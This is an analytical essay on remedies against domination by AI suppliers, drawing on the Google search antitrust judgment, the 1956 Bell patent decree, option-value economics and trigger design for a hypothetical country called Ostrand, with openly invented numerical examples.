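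Mehta's reasoning partly resembles Easterbrook's trust that markets will correct a monopoly. But Mehta had testimony about particular rivals and did not rely on those rivals alone. He also said he was prepared to reconsider the payment ban if the other measures did not substantially restore competition. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, points out that nobody has yet settled the conditions for reconsidering the ban.

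There is little evidence that sharing will be enough. Mehta discussed a study by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues of what would happen if Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had Google's data. It estimated that the share of desktop users who click on a result would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%, and that Bing's market share would change by only about 1%. Mehta thought the study had limits and expected smaller search engines to gain more than Bing. But he accepted that several years of European measures, including compulsory menus for choosing a search engine and, more recently, compulsory data sharing, had made little difference.

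### What supervision takes

The details of the sharing duties took three more months to settle. Mehta explained the final judgment in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). To qualify for any sharing, rivals must meet security standards, pose no risk to national security and show that they plan to compete. The government wanted them to qualify once, but Google persuaded Mehta to make them do so every year, because a company might otherwise collect the data and abandon its plans to compete.

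A qualified rival can display Google's results for up to 40% of its American queries in the first year and for a declining share after that. The limit is meant to push the rival to build its own search engine, because users would not gain an independent alternative from a new brand that permanently resells Google's results.

A Technical Committee of five experts helps the government enforce the judgment. The Justice Department, the states and Google each choose one member, and those three choose the other two. The committee advises on which rivals qualify, how to protect users' privacy and how quickly the 40% limit should fall. Mehta set the judgment's term at six years because he expected setting up the committee and its procedures to take the first year.

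Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026) argues that the duties need technical expertise and robust monitoring over time, and the first disputes support this. Google wanted its lawyers to see everything other companies told the committee in connection with its recommendations. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) of 29 May, Mehta limited the lawyers' access mainly to information the committee had relied on, because rivals might otherwise be afraid to talk to it. Tech Policy Press' *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* says Google has also reportedly haggled over committee members' pay and suggested they work part-time.

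Google faced a government with experienced lawyers and a judge who had spent years on the case. Captive Ostrand would have no equivalent, so a sharing duty there would need the same preparation as inspections. A sale, by contrast, needs most of its expertise at the start.

### After the ruling

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the data sharing in the meantime, arguing that it could not recover its trade secrets even if it later won (The Star, *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data*, 2026). This is a fair objection to calling sharing duties easy to undo. Mehta refused the request in May, but only for the time being, because the sharing was "still months away" and nobody yet had a concrete idea of the harm it might cause (MLex, *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026).

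More than five and a half years after the government sued in October 2020, no rival had received any data under the judgment. In the earlier timeline for Ostrand, the suppliers' power became entrenched in six years.

The government has also appealed and wants the appeals court to reverse the decision allowing payments to Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports that Google wants the court to throw out the finding that it broke the law. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

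Leonie Brinkema, a federal judge in Virginia, made a similar choice. She found that Google had also illegally maintained a monopoly in the software that places advertisements on websites, but declined to break up that business. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) complains that both judges found Google guilty and then let it keep its "dangerous competitive weapons". He works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs for the government in both cases. ITIF's *Breakdown Not Breakup* (2025) had welcomed Mehta's ruling and predicted that his legal standard would make other technology break-ups unlikely, including one of Meta. The prediction has held so far. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that American agencies have tried three times to break up a large technology company and failed each time.

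Meta, which owns Facebook, avoided a break-up because the market had changed by the time of judgment. The Federal Trade Commission sued in 2020 to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the agency had to prove that Meta held a monopoly now, whether or not it had held one before, and had failed to do so because Meta competed with TikTok and YouTube. Easterbrook's followers can cite this as a monopoly that faded, if it ever was one. But the rule also gives companies a reason to delay, since one that holds out long enough may escape a remedy that was justified when the case began. A government that thinks it may need to break up an AI supplier should therefore not rely on this kind of lawsuit to do so.

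### What happened when Bell had to share its patents

The effects of the Google judgment will take years to appear, but economists have had time to measure the results of an older sharing order. In the 1950s the Bell System, which belonged to AT&T, ran most of America's telephone network and made the equipment for it. Its laboratories had invented the transistor. The government accused Bell of shutting other companies out of the market for telephone equipment, and in 1956 the two sides settled in a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce. Bell had to license all its existing patents royalty-free, including those unrelated to telephones. In return, it was not broken up and kept its telephone monopoly.

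In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) studied whether other inventors built more on Bell's technology after the 1956 decree. They counted how often later patents cited Bell's, since inventors have to cite the earlier patents they build on. But these citations could have risen just because inventors were filing more patents of every kind. Watzinger and colleagues therefore matched Bell's patents with similar ones from other owners, which the decree did not affect, and compared the citations to each group.

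In a 2017 version of the paper, Watzinger and colleagues estimated that the decree increased follow-on innovation, measured by citations to Bell's patents, by 17%. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase, which suggests that Bell's patents had been keeping newcomers out. Citations are only a rough measure of useful inventions, and some of the increase might reflect growing interest in Bell's inventions for other reasons. But the matching makes it much harder to explain the result by a general rise in patenting.

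The increase came entirely from outside telecommunications. Watzinger and colleagues found no gain in telephone equipment, the industry that had prompted the lawsuit, and attribute this to Bell's continued control of the market. A small company could now use Bell's patents to build a better telephone exchange, but Bell ran the telephone network and bought its exchanges from its own factory. A company that used the same patents to build a hearing aid or a computer could sell it to anyone. Bell remained whole until another government lawsuit led to its break-up in 1984.

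Duties to share therefore help most where newcomers can reach customers without going through the company that has to share. Suppose Ostrand's suppliers had to license their models to anyone. Small companies might use them to improve crop forecasts or medical scans, which would also be welcome under relative decline. But if the pension office could run its payments only in a supplier's data centre, under a contract it could not leave, a licence would not help a new company win the office as a customer.

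Mehta's order has the same weakness in a milder form. Rivals will get some of Google's data, but Google keeps Chrome, Android and the right to pay for defaults, all of which lead users to its search engine. Google still has less control over its rivals' access to customers than Bell had, because people can open another search site or a chatbot in seconds, while Bell's network was almost the only buyer of telephone exchanges. The failure in telephone equipment is therefore a reason to worry about the Google remedies, but it doesn't establish that they will fail too.

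Ostrand's advisers can include this in their loss table with a few more invented numbers. Suppose a sharing duty causes a loss of 12 under relative decline. Under domination, it causes a loss of 30 if ministries can move to the newcomers and 85 if the suppliers still block them. The duty's largest regret is then smaller than the break-up's only if the chance that ministries can move is above 64%. An adviser who puts the probability of domination at 64% should prefer the break-up even if ministries can certainly move, because its expected loss is 20.8, against 23.5 for sharing.

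### What competition law leaves out

American competition law allows a company to be powerful but forbids it from gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out rivals. A supplier that becomes indispensable to Ostrand because its AI is the best has not broken this law, even if no minister dares to oppose it. The Google case offers two examples of how much this test differs from a test for domination.

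Few publishers can do without the readers Google sends them, but they can keep their articles out of the AI summaries above its search results only by withdrawing from its search index altogether. The government asked Mehta to let them opt out of the summaries while staying in the index. He recognised their difficulty but refused, because the illegal contracts were with phone makers, carriers and browser developers, and because no publisher had testified. On Pettit's definition, the publishers' inability to refuse Google's terms is a reason for concern whether or not those terms harm any rival search engine.

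The government also wanted a ban on retaliation. Motorola, a phone maker, had feared how Google might respond if it made a deal with Microsoft. Mehta found the proposed ban too vague, and pointed out that the government had shown fears of retaliation but no actual cases. It is reasonable for a court that punishes unlawful acts to require actual cases, but an adviser looking for domination would treat the fear itself as evidence, as with the ministers of captive Ostrand. Motorola's fear could have been mistaken, but the adviser would want to know what would have protected the company if the fear was justified.

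Several companies can also dominate a country while competing with one another. Ostrand's three suppliers might compete hard for every contract, so that none has a monopoly and prices stay low. But if all three refuse inspections and reserve the right to cut off a customer without notice, a ministry that switches suppliers is just as vulnerable as before. Splitting the three into nine would not help if all nine used the same terms. A duty to share data can even strengthen the group, since the companies best placed to use a supplier's data are often its largest competitors. Mehta named Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that should have no trouble qualifying for Google's data. Sharing that data may well improve search, but the equivalent in Ostrand would be to give each supplier's data to the other two.

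More competition might also make developers less careful. Suppose the leading supplier is six months ahead of the others and spends three of those months testing each new model for dangers. If Ostrand splits it into two equal companies, neither can pause for three months of testing without letting the other overtake it. Requiring the original supplier to share its best models with rivals could have the same effect by reducing its lead to a few weeks. Ostrand could require the same tests of every developer before a break-up takes effect, but it would need a regulator able to judge the tests. Duties to share older models, or computing power under the supplier's safeguards, would reduce the lead by less.

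Competition law also does little to limit state power. Suppose a supplier gets 10% of its revenue from the government, and a break-up puts all of that business into a new company one fifth the size of the old one. The government would then provide half of the new company's revenue. If a minister demanded a tool for reading journalists' messages, the new company would find it much harder to refuse than the old one. A minister who can order a break-up could also threaten a supplier with one to make it obey. Ostrand should therefore let a court, not a minister, decide on any break-up, although the Google case suggests that the decision could then take five years.

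## Waiting, temporary measures and triggers for doing more

If a court takes five years over a break-up, Ostrand has time to find out whether its suppliers really dominate it, but the suppliers may become entrenched in the meantime. Parliament could try to break them up at once, or start with a milder remedy and do more later. Starting with the milder remedy makes sense only if parliament will learn something by waiting and will still be able to act on it.

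### The value of keeping a choice open

In the 1970s, economists studying decisions about wilderness worked out the value of waiting. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis overvalues irreversible projects when the future benefits are uncertain and people will know more about them later.

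Suppose a government can build a dam that would flood a valley (the numbers are invented). The dam would bring benefits of 2 in the first ten years and 25 after that. If left untouched, the valley is equally likely to be worth 0 or 40 to later generations, and the government will know which in ten years. An analyst who compares averages would build now, because the dam's 27 exceeds the valley's average of 20. But a government that waits can build if the valley turns out to be worth 0 and preserve it if it turns out to be worth 40, so it can expect half of 25 plus half of 40, or 32.5. That is 5.5 more than it would get by building now, even though it forgoes the 2 from the first ten years.

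Option value is the worth of keeping a later choice available until more is known. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, expresses it in a form that comes to

option value = E[max(D, V)] − max(E[D], E[V])

D is the later benefit of the dam, V is the later benefit of the valley and E is the average over the possible outcomes. The first term is the benefit a government can expect if it chooses after learning the actual values of D and V, and the second is the benefit it can expect if it must choose using only their averages. The option value of the valley is 32.5 − 25 = 7.5. Option value can never be negative, because a government can ignore what it learns. Fisher also shows that a company's option to postpone an investment has the same mathematical form.

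According to the OECD, this result requires an opportunity to learn more as well as uncertainty and irreversibility, so a government that waits without learning anything gains nothing. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anybody developed the land. Their proof covers only all-or-nothing projects and cases where benefits rise in proportion to the size of the project. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue, contrary to earlier economists, that the result usually holds for other projects too, though they accept two exceptions.

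### Irreversibility on both sides

Like the dam, a break-up would be hard to undo, because Ostrand could not easily put the suppliers back together. That is a reason to wait, but Ostrand also has a reason to act, because entrenchment is irreversible too.

*Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) describes the same problem in environmental policy. A power company that has installed equipment to clean its smoke cannot get the money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless. But greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time even if emissions fall sharply. A government that acts early will regret the irreversible cost only if the news about the damage turns out to be good, and one that waits will regret the irreversible damage only if the news turns out to be bad.

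Small changes in assumptions can decide whether acting now is better than waiting. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives the example of a $2 billion policy that would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. The pollution disappears at 2% a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year now, and in ten years that will be either $10 or $30, with equal chances. Standard cost-benefit analysis puts the benefit of acting now at $2.5 billion, a net gain of $0.5 billion, but waiting ten years and then acting only if the damage is $30 is better by $87 million. If the pollution disappears at 1% a year instead, acting now is better by $162 million. Acting now is also better, by $98 million, if the rate is still 2% but the government could recover 90% of the cost by cancelling the policy later.

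The last case implies that Ostrand's parliament has less reason to delay a measure it can cheaply undo. It can end a right to inspect with one vote and lose little more than the inspectors' wages. A break-up is closer to the original $2 billion policy, and whether to act or wait depends on how quickly the suppliers' power would become permanent.

Nobody knows that speed, and climate research shows how much assumptions about it can change the answer. Pindyck's 2006 review found that studies that left out a possible catastrophe tended to favour moving slowly, while studies that included one could favour stricter action. But the second group had more or less assumed the catastrophe instead of inferring it from evidence. An adviser who assumes that captive Ostrand will become permanently captive will likewise conclude that it should act now. Viscusi's *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain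 chance of irreversibility* (1985) studied the case where permanence is itself uncertain. Even a small chance of being stuck later should affect the first step. When people may be stuck in either direction, that chance can make the best first step larger or smaller.

### Learning about AI while adopting it

Ostrand's ministries will keep buying AI while parliament decides. Economists have built several models of how fast a society should adopt a technology that may prove harmful. Their advice differs mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn of the harm.

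In Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, people learn by waiting. A new technology makes output grow faster in every sector that adopts it, but it may also cause a disaster, after which some sectors cannot go back to the old technology. The more capable the technology has become by then, the more damage it does. A sector should adopt it when

yearly gain > µ × λ × η × L

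Here µ is the probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which disaster strikes if it is, η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and L is the lasting loss to a sector that is stuck. In an invented example, a ministry would gain 2 a year from adopting, µ is 20%, λ is 10%, η is 50% and L is 300. The right-hand side is 3, which is more than the gain, so the ministry should wait. After ten years without a disaster, µ falls to about 8% and the right-hand side to about 1.3, so the ministry should adopt.

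In this model, it is therefore best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that, over a long enough period, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. Its possible damage also grows faster, and a short delay matters little when the later gains will be so large. Companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. One suggested remedy is to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

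The ministry in the example could also adopt safely by keeping the staff and systems it needs to switch back. If this lowers η from 50% to 20%, the right-hand side falls to 1.2 and the ministry can adopt at once. An exit plan this good has about the same effect here as waiting ten years without incident.

Years without incident are also poor evidence about domination. In the model, the absence of a disaster is reassuring because everyone would notice a disaster. But if editors in captive Ostrand had learned which subject to avoid, ten years would also pass without a supplier cutting off a newspaper. An adviser who applied the model directly would then speed up adoption without having learned anything about domination.

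Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence*, assumes instead that people discover harm by using the technology. Suppose a ministry gains 10 a year from a system that has a 28% chance of being harmful, in which case it also causes 40 a year in damage. Using it for one year has an expected value of 10 − 11.2 = −1.2, so a ministry that could learn nothing would refuse. But if a year of full use reveals the truth and the ministry can then stop, it has a 72% chance of gaining another 10. The two years are then worth −1.2 + 7.2 = 6, and the ministry should adopt at once.

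If the ministry cannot stop, full adoption is worth −1.2 a year, or −2.4 in total. A smaller trial may still be worthwhile. Suppose the ministry uses the system for 40% of its work, which gives it a 40% chance of discovering any harm. It expands to 100% if it discovers none, and must stay at 40% if it does. The trial is worth about 0.3, barely better than refusing. Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, learning by use makes an optimist more cautious and can make a pessimist more willing to try.

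Ostrand has to learn partly by using the supplier's system, because a laboratory test of a model cannot show whether the pension office could manage without its supplier. But using the system also makes the office dependent on it, so Gans's argument for speed applies to Ostrand only as long as ministries can leave in practice. Gans also recommends paying for alternative kinds of AI that few people use yet, since by the time a harm appears, the leading kind may be so far ahead that regulators have no alternative. In Ostrand, that could mean a small contract with a second supplier whose system is slightly worse.

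In both of these models, the government sees the evidence when it appears, but Ostrand's suppliers would probably see it first. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a regulator who doesn't know what a developer is learning, how fast, or whether it is learning anything. They find that the rule that does best in the worst case is a fixed fee for taking part combined with a hard limit on how far development may go.

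Below the limit, the developer pays nothing extra for continuing. This gives the regulator some protection, because the developer is keener to continue, and any news bad enough to make it stop would also make the regulator want to stop. The limit deals with what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, where the developer becomes just confident enough to continue as time passes without an accident, while a regulator with the same information would stop. Without a limit, there may be no bound on how bad the outcome could be for the regulator.

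A regulator who is also learning can move the limit, but only in response to its own beliefs, and a supplier's assurance that everything is going well should not count. For Ostrand, the equivalent would be a ceiling on how many essential public services one supplier may run, raised only when the government's own engineers have shown that they could move those services elsewhere. Like Wald's rule, this one ignores how likely the worst case is, so a harmless supplier might spend years under an unnecessary ceiling. In captive Ostrand, where the regulator has no engineers, the ceiling would never rise. That would be a mistake, but a better one than letting the suppliers set the ceiling.

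### Two stages in Ostrand

In the earlier loss table, Ostrand had to choose one remedy permanently. Suppose it can now start with one remedy and switch to the right one once the truth is known. The figures are again invented.

| First step | Loss under relative decline | Loss under domination if a break-up is still possible later | Loss under domination if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-up now | 40 | 10 | 10 |
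| Scrutiny and access | 8 | 18 | 45 |
| Payments | 0 | 20 | 90 |

The 18 is the sum of 8 for the scrutiny and 10 for the break-up that follows. Without a later break-up, Ostrand faces the same losses from scrutiny and payments as in the one-stage table, which are 45 and 90.

Let p be the probability of domination and q the chance that a break-up is still possible after scrutiny. Starting with scrutiny has an expected loss of 8(1 − p) + (45 − 27q)p, and an immediate break-up has one of 40(1 − p) + 10p. Scrutiny first is the better choice when

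p < 32 / (67 − 27q)

Breaking up the suppliers at once is the better choice if the probability of domination is above 48% when a later break-up is never possible (q = 0), 60% when it is possible half the time (q = 0.5) and 80% when it is always possible (q = 1). An adviser who has seen only the unenforceable law, and puts the probability of domination at 64%, should therefore break up the suppliers at once if q is 0.5 but start with scrutiny if q is above about 0.63.

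Payments need a chance of their own, r, because Ostrand may learn the truth later if nobody is inspecting the suppliers, and by then a break-up may be harder. Scrutiny first beats payments first when

p > 8 / (53 + 27q − 70r)

If q is 0.5 and r is 0.25, this is about 16%. Below 16%, Ostrand should then start with payments; between 16% and 60%, with scrutiny; and above 60%, with a break-up.

If q and r are both 1, scrutiny is never the single best first step. It beats payments only above 80% and an immediate break-up only below 80%, and at exactly 80% all three have an expected loss of 16. A country that can always correct its mistakes may as well make the payments and observe the results. Most of the value of scrutiny in this example comes from making a later correction more likely, so even excellent inspection reports would be of little use if ministries meanwhile signed contracts they could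 never leave.

The chance that a later break-up is still possible, q, falls with time. Suppose the suppliers in captive Ostrand have a 10% chance of becoming entrenched in each year of delay. After a two-year inquiry, q is 0.81 and the threshold for an immediate break-up is 71%. After five years, q is 0.59 and the threshold is 63%. The adviser's estimate of 64% falls between the two thresholds, so the adviser should accept a two-year inquiry but not a five-year one. The table overstates the case for an immediate break-up, though, because it leaves out the time a court might take to decide on one, which could also be five years.

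The inquiry may also get the answer wrong. If it misses three in ten cases of domination, q effectively falls from 0.5 to 0.35, and the threshold for an immediate break-up drops from 60% to 56%.

Temporary measures can raise q. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) notes that a government can begin with policies of limited scope instead of choosing between full action and none. During the inquiry, Ostrand could forbid mergers between the suppliers, refuse contracts that lack a workable way to leave, and keep paying the people who know how to run the old pension system. If these steps raised q from 0.5 to 0.8, they would lower the expected loss by about 2.2 for an adviser who puts the probability of domination at 27%. They are worth taking if the losses they cause are smaller than that. Keeping a few dozen engineers on the payroll would probably meet that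 condition, but delaying every new government system for two years might not.

### Unemployment as a trigger

A country that starts with a mild measure needs a way to decide when to do more. It can leave this to the judgement of whoever is in power, or it can set a trigger, a condition fixed in advance that starts or ends a measure when it is met. Anthropic's economic framework goes partway towards using triggers by sorting policies according to how far unemployment has risen in the United States.

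| Unemployment | Situation | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Normal total, but many people changing jobs | Capital accounts, training grants, top-up pay for people who have to take a worse-paid job |
| About 10% | As in a recession | Longer unemployment benefits, help for the industries hit hardest |
| Above historical peaks | No precedent | Lasting income support, new taxes, perhaps a basic income or a public AI fund |

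At the middle level, Anthropic would also support rules to slow the replacement of workers if the rules applied to every company. It chose unemployment as the main trigger because governments measure it regularly and most people understand it. It also wants governments to watch wages, labour's share of income, how many people have stopped looking for work and how many have less work than they want.

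The framework distinguishes a temporary shock from a lasting fall in the demand for workers, and warns that some measures suited to the first could make the second worse, because they would tie income more closely to employment when a society might need to loosen that link. Top-up pay, for example, goes only to people who have found another job. If jobs became permanently scarce, it would give nothing to the people who needed it most, and those who did find work would have another reason not to offend their employer. Anthropic expects to phase out some of its early measures if conditions move towards the highest level.

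Unemployment triggers have a poor record even for their intended purpose. Since 1970, the American Extended Benefits programme has lengthened unemployment benefits in states with high unemployment. *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration* explains that the programme rarely starts because its thresholds are so strict and states can so easily opt out of the milder ones. Congress has had to pass temporary extensions in every recession for forty years. National unemployment did not pass 6.5%, one of the programme's thresholds, until ten months after the recession that began in December 2007.

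The programme can also stop too soon. During the pandemic, at least 300,000 Americans lost their extended benefits early, while unemployment was still very high, according to California Policy Lab's *Extended Unemployment Benefits Are Being “Turned Off”*. One trigger depended on how many people were collecting benefits but left out everyone who had already moved on to an extension, so the count fell as people stayed out of work longer. *Why Extended UI Benefits Turned Off Early in 33 States* gives the example of Minnesota, where many people lost these benefits while long-term unemployment was high.

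An earlier trigger also has drawbacks. Acosta, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations*, find that extending unemployment benefits substantially affects the unemployment rate when benefits are short, but hardly affects it when they are already long. AEI, an American think tank, adds that nobody can know how lawmakers would respond to a future recession, so the fear that they will do too little may be mistaken. That is a reasonable argument for leaving recessions to Congress, which will still be able to pass laws when one arrives. The argument is weaker in Ostrand, where parliament has to prepare for a time when it may no longer dare to act.

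Better timing would not make unemployment a good trigger for remedies against domination. Suppose unemployment in captive Ostrand stays at 5% because people who lose office jobs find work as carers and electricians. The country then stays at the lowest level of Anthropic's framework, even though its ministers cannot overrule the suppliers. In answerable Ostrand, unemployment might reach 12% while every court order still worked, so the trigger would fire in the version that does not need remedies against domination. Even if it fired in captive Ostrand, it would mostly start income remedies. Tracking the labour share as well would not help, because it is the same in both versions.

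Anthropic's framework is a plan for lost jobs, and none of this is a criticism of it as one. But a government that adopted it as its whole plan for AI would have no trigger for a control remedy.

### Triggers based on contestability

The signs of contestability described earlier can become triggers if parliament attaches a number and a consequence to them. Ostrand might adopt these three:

| Condition | What it starts | What ends it |
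|---|---|---|
| A ministry cannot run an essential service for a week without its supplier | The supplier gets no new contracts for essential services | Two successful tests in a row |
| A supplier has not obeyed a final court order after 30 days | Inspectors work inside the supplier, at its expense | Two years in which it obeys every order on time |
| One supplier runs more than half of all essential services | The government pays another supplier to keep a working alternative | A share below 40% for two years |

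The first and third conditions can reveal dependence before anyone has abused it. This early warning matters because, as *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues, rules for AI often arrive only after design choices have had effects that law cannot easily reverse. Each of the three conditions triggers measures that Ostrand can later stop. None triggers a break-up, which is too damaging to follow automatically from a failed test, though a series of failures would be good evidence to put before a court.

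Suppose a ministry fails the one-week test in 80% of captive countries and 10% of answerable ones. Out of 20 captive countries and 80 answerable ones, 16 captive and 8 answerable countries would fail, so a failure raises the probability of domination from 20% to 67%. Parliament could instead wait for two failures in a row. If the results were independent, only 1% of answerable countries would then meet the trigger, but only 64% of captive ones would. If the test is annual, waiting would also delay action by a year. One failure should be enough for a ban on new contracts, since a mistaken ban does modest harm.

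#### Gaming

A supplier that knows the date of the test can lend the ministry its best engineers for a fortnight to help it pass. If the date and the service are drawn by lot the day before, the supplier has to keep every ministry ready to leave it at any time of year, which is what parliament wanted. The 50% limit is easier to evade. A supplier can stop at 49%, or move some contracts to a company it secretly controls, so the audit office has to count contracts by who provides the computing power and the model as well as by whose name is on them. Court orders are open to the trick described earlier, in which suppliers obey in small cases and frighten off anyone with a large one.

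Officials can cheat as well. A minister who wants to punish a supplier could make a test fail by sending the experienced staff on leave. The people who run the test should therefore not work for the minister, and the supplier should be able to challenge the result in court. The ban on new contracts should stay in force while the court decides.

#### False readings

The American benefit trigger stopped counting the people who had been out of work longest. A trigger that counts lawsuits or complaints would have the same fault, because customers who have given up no longer complain. The court-order condition in the table is weak because it detects no problem in a country where nobody sues. The one-week test is stronger because it doesn't depend on a customer being brave enough to sue or complain.

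A measure can also end because it is working. If a supplier obeys every court order for two years because inspectors are in its offices, it meets the condition for removing them and may then go back to its old conduct. Ostrand could withdraw the inspectors in steps, starting with half, and bring them all back after a single violation. It also helps to make the condition for ending a measure harder to satisfy than the condition for starting it, as with the shares of 40% and 50%. Otherwise a supplier whose share moved between 49% and 51% would enter and leave the scheme every few months.

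#### Who declares that a condition has been met

Somebody has to announce that the pension office failed its test, and in captive Ostrand the minister would prefer not to. Publishing the raw result the same day would help by letting outsiders see what the minister was ignoring. As a stronger safeguard, Parliament could provide that the ban on new contracts starts on 1 March every year unless the audit office has certified a successful test by then. To prevent the ban after a failed test, a captured auditor would then have to sign a false certificate, which is riskier than withholding the result.

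A government hostile to one supplier could abuse this default by underfunding the audit office, so that no certificate was issued and the ban took effect against a company that had done nothing wrong. Like laws written with a hostile executive in mind, the trigger needs a second route, so any court should be able to accept a successful test in place of the certificate. For the same reason, a missing certificate should never trigger anything more severe than scrutiny or a pause in new contracts.

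Parliament could still repeal the whole scheme under pressure from the suppliers. It could make that harder by requiring that any repeal take effect only after the next election, which would give voters a chance to object. The delay would also keep a badly designed trigger in force for longer.

### Why expiry dates can favour the powerful

Many temporary measures end on a set date rather than when a condition is met, which is simple, but the problem may not be over by then. When the American pandemic benefit programmes expired, access to unemployment benefits fell by 43 to 45% nationally, and the gain in employment was small at best (Bell, Forbes and von Wachter, 2022, *Expirations of Pandemic Jobless Programs Caused an Unprecedented Drop in Access*). The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How to replace COVID relief deadlines with automatic ‘triggers’* had proposed ending such benefits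 when data showed that the economy had recovered.

An expiry date on a control remedy also means that supporters must win a vote to keep it, when otherwise opponents would have to win one to repeal it. Suppose Ostrand's right to inspect the suppliers expires every two years, and supporters have an 80% chance of renewing it each time. The right has only a 33% chance of surviving five renewals. If it had no expiry date and the suppliers had a 5% chance of repealing it every two years, it would have a 77% chance of lasting those ten years. These figures are invented, but the difference between them is realistic. The suppliers need only delay a renewal bill until the right expires, and they can afford to keep the same lobbyists for ten years, while most of the citizens who wanted inspections will have forgotten the scandal that angered them.

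If the diagnosis was right, suppliers also gain power over the government as time passes. Ministers independent enough to pass an inspection law in the first year may depend on the suppliers by the fifth. The parliament deciding whether to renew an expiring law would then be weaker than the one that passed it. Suppliers who know the expiry date can also wait until after it to do anything they don't want inspectors to see.

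An expiry date is useful when a measure gives someone dangerous power. If parliament lets a ministry seize data centres in an emergency, that power should lapse after a few months unless parliament renews it, because the ministry will want to keep it. Whoever gains power from a measure should have to win a vote to extend it. By that rule, emergency powers should expire, and inspection rights should last until the suppliers have met a published condition. The rule protects less when the government controls parliament, since it can renew its emergency powers as often as it likes.

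Supplier contracts should expire too. If a contract ends after five years, the supplier has to ask for renewal, and the ministry can leave without having to fight its way out of a permanent contract. But the expiry date helps only if the ministry has an alternative by then. If it has no other supplier and no staff of its own to do the work, it will sign again on whatever terms the supplier offers.
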